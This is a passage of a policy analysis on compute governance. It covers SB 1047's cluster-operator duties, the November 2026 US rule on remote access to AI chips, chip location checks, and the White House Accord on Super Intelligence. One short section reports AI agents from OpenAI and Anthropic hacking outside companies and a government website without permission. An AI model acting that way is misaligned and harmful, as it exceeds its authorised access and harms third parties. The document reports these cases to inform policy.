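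Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had made either rule final. This ended the order's instructions to collect reports on training runs and clusters. His own 2021 order stayed in force, so the identity checks on foreign customers still had a legal basis, but those checks would not have identified who was training a frontier model. Congress had never written the reporting duties into law, so a new president could end them by revoking the order.

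### SB 1047: duties for developers and cluster operators

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have imposed statutory duties on both developers and operators of computing clusters. It defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, based on average market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, also produced a covered model.

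The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could train AI, had connections of over 100 gigabits per second and could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. This closely followed the federal definition. The bill did not specify the bit length of an operation, so the threshold could mean 100,000 H100 chips in 16-bit arithmetic or 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic.

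When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record the customer's identity, payment method and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator had to repeat these steps before each further use on that scale. To limit the effect on privacy, it could accept a company's contact details instead of an individual's.

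| | Developer | Cluster operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write a safety protocol and send the attorney general a redacted copy | Identify the customer and assess whether it intends to train a covered model |
| Shutdown | Be able to stop the training and every copy of the model it controls | Be able to shut down the machines on which the customer trains or runs models |
| Records and reports | Report safety incidents within 72 hours; hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 | Log the customer's access; keep records for seven years and hand them over on request |
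| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for later violations | $50,000, then $100,000 for later violations, with a limit of $10 million for related violations |

The two shutdown duties complemented each other, since the operator could switch off the machines if a developer lost control of a model or refused to stop it. The bill required a developer to describe in its safety protocol when it would shut a model down, but it required an operator only to have the ability to switch off the machines and did not specify when the operator must use it. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a shutdown, but this might take time in an emergency.

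The bill also only partly linked operators' records to developers' safety protocols. It required an operator to ask whether a customer meant to train a covered model, but not to ask for the customer's safety protocol or tell the attorney general what it had learned. The attorney general could have found an undeclared training run by comparing operators' records with developers' filed protocols, but only after requesting the operators' records. The bill left out the stronger link that Heim and colleagues proposed, under which a developer would get no computing power until it had notified the government.

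The penalties were uneven. A developer that used $100 million of compute to train a model could owe $10 million for a first violation, 200 times the operator's maximum of $50,000. An operator might have seen little reason to risk losing such a customer to avoid a fine of that size. However, the developer's penalty applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while the operator could be fined for a purely procedural failure.

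SB 1047 would also have voided any contract that shifted liability under the act to another company in return for access to a product or service. Courts could have held affiliated companies jointly liable if they had deliberately structured themselves to avoid liability. These clauses would have made it harder for a developer to pass its liability to a subsidiary with no money.

### Support, opposition and the veto

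Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *SB 1047* (2024), calls the bill's requirements "not onerous". It argues that the bill would cover only models costing over $100 million, that developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments, and that developers would need to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the bill as the best "light-touch bill" anyone was likely to get.

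The California Chamber of Commerce and the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should regulate frontier models. Anthropic instead asked for amendments and, after legislators made some of them, concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

The argument was mostly about developers, but cloud companies had their own reasons for concern, since the privacy and cost objections to the federal identity checks could apply to California's too. Microsoft had nevertheless publicly called in 2023 for know-your-customer checks on the largest AI customers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June 2024, an earlier draft of the California bill would also have required cluster operators to publish uniform prices and barred them from discriminating unlawfully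 between customers. These rules might have weakened the special terms that tie some developers to their cloud providers, but legislators removed them before the final vote.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, his main objection was that the bill regulated models by size rather than by the risks of their use, so it would impose strict rules on a large model in a harmless setting but miss a small one in a dangerous setting. He also warned that a law limited to the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

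This objection applies only partly to the cluster duties. Someone training a small model does not need a large cluster, so identity checks at clusters would miss that person. But for a large model in a harmless setting, the duties would require little more than some paperwork and a way to switch off the machines. They would also apply before training, when nobody knows how people will use the model, so a regulator who wants advance notice of large training runs has to use size or cost as a guide.

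Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, returned with the narrower SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto. In the meantime, Newsom had asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report focused heavily on transparency by developers. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the new law as guardrails on frontier model development. This shift towards transparency probably explains why SB 53 dropped the cluster duties, along with the shutdown requirement, the compulsory audit and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. That explanation is an inference, since Newsom objected to which models SB 1047 covered, not to its treatment of cluster operators.

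### One run on two clouds

The earlier example, in which a developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations and splits them equally between two cloud providers, shows how these designs would have worked. Each provider would see 0.6 × 10^26 operations.

Under Egan and Heim's scheme with a threshold of 10^26, the customer would trigger the 50% warning at both cloud providers but would not have to complete the full checks at either. If the providers compared their warnings, they would discover the split. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, so Egan and Heim want official guidance on what is lawful. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they share without revealing the others. The customer could still avoid every warning by splitting the work equally among three providers, which would keep it at 40% of the threshold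 with each.

Heim and colleagues would have providers measure the speed of a customer's computing as well as the total amount. If a developer trained for 45 days with one cloud provider and then 45 days with another, each provider would see chips working at the speed of a reportable run. Speed would reveal less if both halves ran at once, because each provider would see only half the combined speed.

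They also argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it impractical to split a training run between providers. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation as the last, so if the threshold is just above existing models, a developer would need more than ten providers to hide the next one. This is persuasive for a run of 10^27 operations, especially as five companies own most of the world's AI compute, but not for a run only 20% over the threshold, which a developer could split between two providers.

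Cloud companies' reports under the federal order would not have revealed a training run split between two clouds. If the developer was American, the clouds had no duty to report the run, though the developer would still have had to report all of it. If the developer was foreign, both clouds would have verified its identity, but neither would have handled enough of the computation to have to report a large run.

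SB 1047 would have had much the same result. Half the run was not enough to train a covered model, so neither operator would clearly have had to check the customer. The attorney general might have argued that the rented chips were "sufficient" because they could have trained such a model over a longer rental, but the bill set no period for this test. The developer would still have owed all its own duties, and using two shell companies would not necessarily have helped it avoid them, since the bill's definition of a person included a group acting together. But the attorney general would not have had the cluster operators' records that could expose a developer who said nothing.

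### A developer with its own cluster

If a developer had bought 33,000 chips and trained a model in its own data centre using just over 10^26 operations, SB 1047's duties for cluster operators would not have applied, because they applied only when a customer used the cluster. The developer would still have needed a safety protocol, an audit and the ability to shut the model down, but no other company would have had to keep a record of the run.

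The federal order was stronger in this case because it covered clusters whether or not their owners rented them out. A developer with 100,000 chips would have had to report both the cluster and the training run, though both reports would have come from the same company. With 33,000 chips, the developer would have had to report only the run.

Egan and Heim thought that extending their scheme to in-house computing would probably require a new executive order. Heim and colleagues suggest that the regulator might have to inspect in-house data centres itself. They also support a registry of sales and transfers of advanced chips. The registry would show that the developer had received 33,000 chips even if the developer reported nothing, unless it had bought them through undisclosed intermediaries. Neither the federal order nor SB 1047 required chip suppliers to report those sales.

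## The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to AI chips

Most of chip suppliers' duties under US export controls previously ended on delivery. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier must also find out whom a foreign data centre serves, and the data centre may need a US licence before it rents chips it already owns to a Chinese company. The rule, issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, gives chip suppliers and compute providers linked duties concerning the same customers.

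### Renting chips that Chinese companies could not buy

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Since November 2023, a supplier has also needed a licence to sell these chips to any company headquartered in China, or to its subsidiaries, wherever the buyer is, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The same requirement covers companies headquartered in Macau and in more than twenty countries under a US arms embargo, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. Below, a "restricted company" is one that is headquartered in any of these places, or whose ultimate parent is.

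In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China and began to consider applications case by case, so the restrictions are not a complete ban. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) lists strict conditions, such as testing in the US and safeguards on remote access.

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through a cloud service was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import advanced chips and rent them to a company in Shanghai that could not have bought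 them.

Import figures indirectly indicate how much computing power Chinese companies rented. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced US AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), which links the rise to data centres built to supply computing power to China. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asia. But the imports overstate the rentals, because other customers use the same data centres and smugglers may have sent some chips on to China.

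The Biden administration had tried to control the spread of computing power with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, on terms that varied by destination. It would also have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* describes. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced in BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would withdraw the rule. It did not formally repeal it for another 18 months, and in the meantime data centres had some reason to think they could lawfully serve Chinese customers.

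### What triggers the licence requirement

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect immediately, but the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to a large amount of computing power.

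The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP ratings of all the chips concerned:

aggregate TPP = number of chips × TPP of each chip

National Law Review puts the TPP of an Nvidia H100 at 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the threshold. Only 223 of the newer B300 chips are needed to exceed it. The threshold is lower than the limit in the earlier AI Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

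TPP measures capacity, so the requirement applies as soon as a restricted company has access to enough chips, even though 758 H100s running at 40% of their peak would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A data centre can check this access from its contracts, without inspecting the customer's work.

A restricted company might try to stay below the threshold by renting 500 H100s in each of several buildings. The rule therefore adds up the capacity of "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources and balance their workloads as a single system. A digital connection is enough to link them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether an operator must also add together the chips it rents to separate restricted companies.

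Two unconnected data centres with different owners do not appear to count as linked. A Chinese developer could therefore rent 700 H100s from each, and neither rental would exceed the threshold. This is the familiar problem of a training run split between two clouds, but the threshold is so low that a developer would need dozens of separate providers to assemble a frontier-sized cluster.

The rule also does not cover data centres in the United States. Chips installed there have not left the country, so the rule does not apply to a Chinese company that rents them, as National Law Review points out. Commerce's unfinished 2024 proposal on identifying foreign cloud customers would have covered such rentals.

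### Checks on customers and their customers

A supplier that wants to show it did not know about a prohibited use must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and be able to give that information to BIS. The checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. The supplier therefore has to examine its customer's customers, which few suppliers of goods do.

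A chip supplier cannot protect itself by not asking how its chips will be used. US export law already treats awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable as knowledge of it. Under the new rule, if a data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This makes it risky to sell to data centres that keep poor records, and gives them a commercial reason to keep better ones.

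Data centres also have to check whom their customers serve. According to BIS's explanation of the rule, a data centre can be serving a restricted company through an unrestricted customer if that customer trains models for the company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it. A Singaporean start-up that rents 800 H100s and sells access to its model to a Chinese bank might fall within this wording. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects data centres to need new contract terms to learn about such arrangements, and their customers may need similar terms with their own customers.

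Suppliers must also warn recipients in writing when a shipment does not need a licence. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the warning must state that a later rental above the threshold would need a licence and that whoever provides the rental must apply for it. The recipient then cannot easily claim ignorance if it later rents to a Chinese customer.

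The rule is most unusual in how it treats such a later rental. BIS treats a change from a permitted to a prohibited use as a "transfer (in-country)", even if the chips stay in the same racks under the same owner. Whoever has the chips must obtain a licence, including an operator that had no part in importing them. Building the chips into a server made outside the US does not remove this duty. Export law often does not apply to foreign products with a small share of American parts, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies cannot rely on that allowance when they know of a prohibited use.

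Data centres that already served restricted companies on a large scale must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then is not enough. BIS has not defined the "significant volume" of computing power that makes an existing arrangement subject to this deadline, though it probably means the 12 million threshold. The stated penalty for continuing without a licence is "future export restrictions". BIS may struggle to fine a company with no American business, but a data centre that loses access to new Nvidia chips will find it hard to compete.

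### Chip designers, factories and five more countries

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent advanced chips could design its own and have a foreign factory make them. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already introduced checks for contract manufacturers such as TSMC and for packagers, which assemble and test finished chips. Both must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have specific grounds for deciding otherwise, such as the designer having a trusted status, either "approved" or "authorised".

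The November rule removes some of the other grounds. Manufacturers and packagers now also need a licence to transfer certain AI chips to any destination if the chips' designer is neither approved nor authorised. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Taking Stock*, authorised designers must have their headquarters in Taiwan or certain partner countries, have no Chinese parent and accept set conditions. Authorisation is also now temporary and depends on a recent application for approval. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) predicts immediate disruption for Israeli designers not already approved, because Israel is not a partner country.

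Suppliers now also need a licence to send advanced chips to most recipients in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the recipient plans to do with them. BIS sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will be diverted to China. Holland & Knight adds that a licence requirement also applies to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved entities. When reviewing applications for the five countries, BIS will consider how good each country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the US.

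The Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list. Commerce also says it may impose import restrictions or tighter licensing on countries that tolerate evasion, so the rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies. Malaysia already seems to be tightening oversight of data centres. In November 2026 its trade minister said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

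Companies headquartered in the US, and their foreign subsidiaries, can receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. The exemption does not cover the data-centre rule, so an American cloud company in Singapore can import chips under this exemption but needs a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese tenant.

The data-centre rule has its own exemption for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content, for example in online shops and social media apps. The system must do nothing else and cannot generate new content, and the supplier must report the arrangement to BIS. Recommender systems run on the same kind of chips as language models, so the data centre has to find out what its tenant is using the chips for or trust the tenant's word. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*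 (2026) points out that BIS's explanation seems to require existing recommender customers to have a licence after 90 days, although the exemption implies that they never need one.

### A Malaysian data centre with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian data-centre operator lawfully imported 4,000 H100s to Johor in 2025. It rents 600 of them, about 9.5 million TPP, to a Singaporean subsidiary of a company headquartered in Beijing, and needs no licence to do so. In January 2027 the subsidiary asks for 200 more, which would bring its total to about 12.7 million TPP. The operator must now obtain a US licence before it provides them, although the chips have been in the data centre for over a year and the contract is between two companies in Southeast Asia.

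Small changes to the facts can alter the result:

| Arrangement | TPP available to the Chinese company | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It rents 600 of the 4,000 chips | 9.5 million | No licence |
| It rents 800 of the 4,000 chips | 12.7 million | The operator needs a licence |
| A Malaysian firm rents 800 chips to train a model for it | 12.7 million | The operator needs a licence if it knows about the arrangement |
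| It rents 600 chips from each of two large, unconnected data centres | 9.5 million at each | Probably no licence |
| It rents 600 chips in a data centre that has only 1,000 | 9.5 million | Below the new threshold, but BIS says its 2023 rule already covers a tenant that uses more than half of a data centre's computing power |

If the operator was already renting 800 chips to the subsidiary when the rule took effect, it would have until 17 February 2027 to obtain the licence. BIS would consider the application case by case, whereas it still presumes it will refuse most direct sales to Chinese companies. The Beijing company might therefore get permission to rent chips that it could not get permission to buy.

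Now suppose the operator orders another 1,000 chips. Its supplier needs a licence because Malaysia is on the list of five countries, even if every tenant is Malaysian. The supplier must also ask how the operator checks its tenants. If the operator doesn't know who owns the Singaporean subsidiary, that is a warning sign the supplier must resolve before shipping.

Katten advises operators to write contracts that ban resale to restricted companies and reserve the right to audit and cut off tenants. It also advises them to track how much computing power each group of related customers can use. It recommends that banks lending to data centres add similar terms to their loans. Banks that do so will have their own reasons to check on tenants, even though the rule imposes no duty on lenders.

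### Access to chips and the safety of models

The rule links two of the three layers, but it is a national security measure. BIS justifies it on the grounds that hostile states could use AI to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The rule therefore restricts access to computing power according to who controls the customer. If a Canadian developer rented 100,000 H100s in the Johor data centre, the rule would not require it to test its model, protect the weights or report an incident, and no one would have to tell BIS about the training run. The rule does not exempt a careful Chinese developer, though BIS could in principle consider its safety practices when deciding on a licence.

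The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. That control applied to developers, since a US company would have needed a licence to send the weights of certain large models abroad. Its removal changes little in practice because the government never enforced it. US export controls now restrict a Chinese company's access to the machines that could train a frontier model, but they include no control written specifically for the weights of a finished model.

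Even so, the new checks could be useful for safety. Data centres outside the US now have a strong reason to find out who owns their large customers, whether those customers are training models and for whom. In 2023, Egan and Heim wanted compute providers to collect much of the same information. A safety rule could build on these records by also requiring the size of a customer's training run and proof that the customer had notified a regulator. But it would have to cover every large customer and include data centres in the US, where the leading American developers probably do most of their training.

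Like Suleyman's proposal to sell chips only to buyers who accept safety standards, the rule binds compute providers abroad through the hardware they need. This depends on American chips remaining much better than the alternatives. A data centre in Johor could switch to Chinese chips if they became good enough, and the conditions would then no longer bind it.

### The dispute over BIS's authority

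BIS's power comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) argues that the new rule appears to extend this power to a service that non-US companies provide, and doubts whether the Act allows all of it. Before the rule, BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it power over remote access. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the agency thought it needed a new law.

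BIS has a reasonable argument that its authority covers new sales. Export controls have long depended on how a buyer will use a product, and refusing to ship chips because a data centre will rent them to a Chinese company follows the same principle. The argument is weaker for chips that are already installed. BIS has some support in existing regulations, which define an in-country transfer to include a change in an item's end use, but a court might doubt that a data centre transfers anything when it gives a new customer remote access. BIS's earlier support for the bill doesn't settle the question, because agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

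The 2023 rule required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" headquartered in a restricted country. BIS now makes the more contentious claim that this wording always covered chips sent to a third country on such a company's behalf, including when the company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, some rentals that the industry treated as a lawful alternative to buying chips have involved violations since 2023. BIS advises companies that broke the requirement to report themselves.

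The word "for" can have this meaning, since someone can buy a chip for a customer without delivering it. But the history weakens BIS's case. The agency had twice said that providing computing power was not an export, and the 2023 text did not mention rentals. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule for October 17 Advanced Semiconductor* observed at the time that when BIS corrected that rule in 2024, it did not discuss whether it might add controls on cloud services. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's statements about past deals "significant but contestable", and National Law Review mocks them as a surprise to companies across China and Southeast Asia.

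A company that rented most of a data centre to a Chinese tenant in 2024 must now decide whether to report itself. Doing so means admitting to a violation that a court might later find never happened, but the company risks a heavier penalty if it stays silent and BIS turns out to be right.

The government may have been divided over whether to issue the rule. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. An agency doesn't usually disclaim authorship of its own rule, and WilmerHale takes the phrase as a sign of that division.

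### Bills in Congress and the location of chips

The Remote Access Security Act would settle much of the argument about future rentals by giving BIS explicit power over remote access to controlled technology. The House of Representatives passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it has not become law. If it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

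The AI OVERWATCH Act deals with direct sales and would let Congress review and block exports of advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, much as it can with arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026, soon after the administration relaxed its policy on the H200. The bill would limit a president's freedom to loosen the controls. This matters for any linked duty that relies on them, because there would be little point in checking who rented chips in Malaysia if Chinese companies could buy them freely.

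The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, addresses smuggling. It would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location after export, and suppliers to tell BIS if they learned that a chip was somewhere it should not be. A trusted server could check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a chip in Johor could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, whereas a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26. A slow reply would not prove that the chip had moved, because a congested network could also cause the delay, but a reply in under 26 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen.

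Nvidia has objected to building such controls into its chips. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that "kill switches" and hidden means of access would create weaknesses for hackers to exploit and damage trust in American technology. Supporters of the bill reply that checking a chip's location does not require the power to switch it off. Later that year Nvidia developed optional software that lets data-centre operators track where their chips are, which suggests that such tracking is feasible. But an optional tool is unlikely to catch smugglers, who would not install it, and any compulsory feature with a security flaw would still carry the risks Reber described.

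Nvidia also argues that keeping its chips out of China helps Chinese competitors such as Huawei. Supporters of the controls answer that China cannot yet make enough advanced chips to meet its own demand, so each American chip sold there adds to what Chinese developers can do. Nvidia has a financial interest in the sales, but its argument could prove right in the long run if the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

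Location checks could show that a chip had been moved from Johor to Shenzhen, but not that a company in Shenzhen was remotely using a chip in Johor. Only the data centre's own records could reveal that use.

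## The White House Accord and the proposed industry regulator

The November rule binds chip suppliers and compute providers but sets no standard for model safety. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, commits the companies to checks on their models but is voluntary. One of the six is Nvidia, the largest chip supplier. Some people in industry and government want to go further and create a permanent regulator like FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers.

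### The incidents of 2026

AI agents are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their agents hacked other companies without permission during 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Eastland (2026) adds in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that OpenAI's agents targeted an Australian government website.

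These incidents strengthened the case for rules because the victims were outsiders. A customer who distrusts a developer can buy from another, but a company attacked by a developer's agent may have no dealings with that developer. The incidents are also relevant to compute providers because whoever owns the machines an agent runs on can switch it off.

In June Trump had already signed an order on government access to advanced models before their release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order requests a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Companies take part voluntarily. Officials remained wary of independent evaluators, many of whom have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Eastland treats the Accord's support for outside evaluation as a change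 in the administration's position.

### Four layers of control

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the one-page text, according to press reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, and two people familiar with the meeting told Politico that Huang and government officials also helped shape the wording. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX.

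Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of the text. Each company commits to four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any faults
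- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The upper three layers depend on the controls in the first. The Accord sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be, so an auditor can confirm that a control works as the company intended even if it was designed to do very little. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord also names no common auditor or single testing method. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objects that companies can "define what counts as safety", as MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) reports. Zuckerberg responded to such criticism by saying that the Accord is only a start.

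### The December milestones

On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. It had adopted a charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). CNA (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed the first dates for carrying out the Accord.

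| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team; hire an external auditor; announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The dates make the promises easier to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. But the auditors will be in place up to a month before the minimum standards exist, and the companies will write those standards themselves. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no date for finishing an audit and no penalty for missing a deadline.

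### What Nvidia's signature covers

Nvidia has made the same commitments as OpenAI, but they do not cover most of its business. As worded in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the commitments apply to "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", and the first of the four layers requires a company to monitor "its models". The four layers would cover Nvidia's own Nemotron models if those count as frontier models, a term the text does not define.

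The best argument for a wider duty rests on an earlier sentence, which makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely". Nvidia's chips are its own technology. But even on that reading, Nvidia would only have to make chips that work safely and as intended, and a chip works as intended even when it trains an undeclared model for an unknown buyer.

Nvidia's signature therefore creates no duty to check buyers, record where chips go or refuse a sale. Those duties still come from export controls. An auditor could examine all of Nvidia's controls on Nemotron without checking any sales records. In the week of the December meeting, Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee to answer questions about chips reaching China, a subject the Accord does not cover.

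The other signatories' hardware businesses fall outside it too, and neither Google nor SpaceX has promised to find out what customers train on its chips. Nvidia's signature might still have some political use. The company has now declared the four layers "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", which would make it awkward for it to oppose a law that limited large chip sales to developers who had adopted them.

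### The companies that did not sign

Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and AMD's Lisa Su attended the White House lunch but did not sign the accord. Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai next to Musk, Nadella next to Bezos* reports that the heads of two other chip companies, Micron and Broadcom, were also at the table. Of the five companies that Epoch AI estimates own most of the world's AI compute, only Google and Meta signed.

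*Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, by Ee and O'Brien, records that Amazon and Microsoft joined an earlier set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. Nvidia joined that September. The text for the September group, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), acknowledged that "different AI actors have different responsibilities depending on their roles", which the Accord does not. But it gave compute providers and chip suppliers no duties of their own.

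Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the Accord, so it does not cover their own models. Their absence and AMD's make less difference to hosting and chips, because signing would have placed no duty on those businesses. AMD's absence would matter more if Nvidia ever attached safety conditions to its sales, since a buyer who disliked the conditions could turn to AMD.

The absence of Microsoft and Amazon, which host many of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, also matters in practice, because the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. A standard for containing a model that tries to break into other systems would be better if the companies hosting the model had helped to write it. Microsoft and Amazon may still contribute. Faisal reports that the task force will now deal with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Microsoft helped to found in 2023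 and Amazon joined in 2024.

### How a promise could become enforceable

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but other laws could give parts of it legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and has long used this power against firms that broke their published privacy policies. It could treat false claims about safety checks the same way. The December milestones help because a claim to have hired an auditor is easier to test than a promise of "robust" controls. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the task force, which gives him good information but also a stake in the Accord's success.

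Investors can also sue under securities law if Anthropic's listing documents falsely state that an independent committee oversees its safety controls. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs among those already investigating AI companies more aggressively.

State law may provide the most direct way to make the Accord's voluntary commitments binding. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so a developer that copied the Accord's four layers into that framework would be legally required to follow them. Contracts could work in a similar way. A federal agency could buy only from companies that had completed an audit, and a compute provider could require the same before renting out a large cluster.

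Congress could also write the commitments into law. The Accord says only that this "may make sense" over time, but Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describes as containing many of the same principles.

Competitors that meet to agree standards may, however, break competition law. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Courts are more willing to tolerate joint rule-making when a statute authorises it and a public agency supervises it, which is one attraction of FINRA's structure.

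### Where FINRA gets its authority

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 brokerage firms, which largely fund it. Its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which bars nearly all brokers from dealing with the public unless they belong to a registered association. For most brokers FINRA is the only one available, so a firm it expels loses its business. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

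Congress built this system in stages. In 1938 it let brokers form associations under the SEC's supervision, but joining was voluntary. The law let an association bar its members from giving trade discounts to nonmembers, so staying out was expensive. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

Courts limit how much a private regulator can do alone. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI regulator that could block a model's release would probably also need a public agency above it, with staff who could judge technical disputes quickly.

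FINRA also regulates only brokers, not banks, insurers or investment advisers, even when a single company operates in several of these sectors. Bernard Madoff owned a brokerage that FINRA examined, but he ran his fraud through an advisory business. After the fraud collapsed in 2008, FINRA said it had no authority over that business.

### Proposals for an AI equivalent

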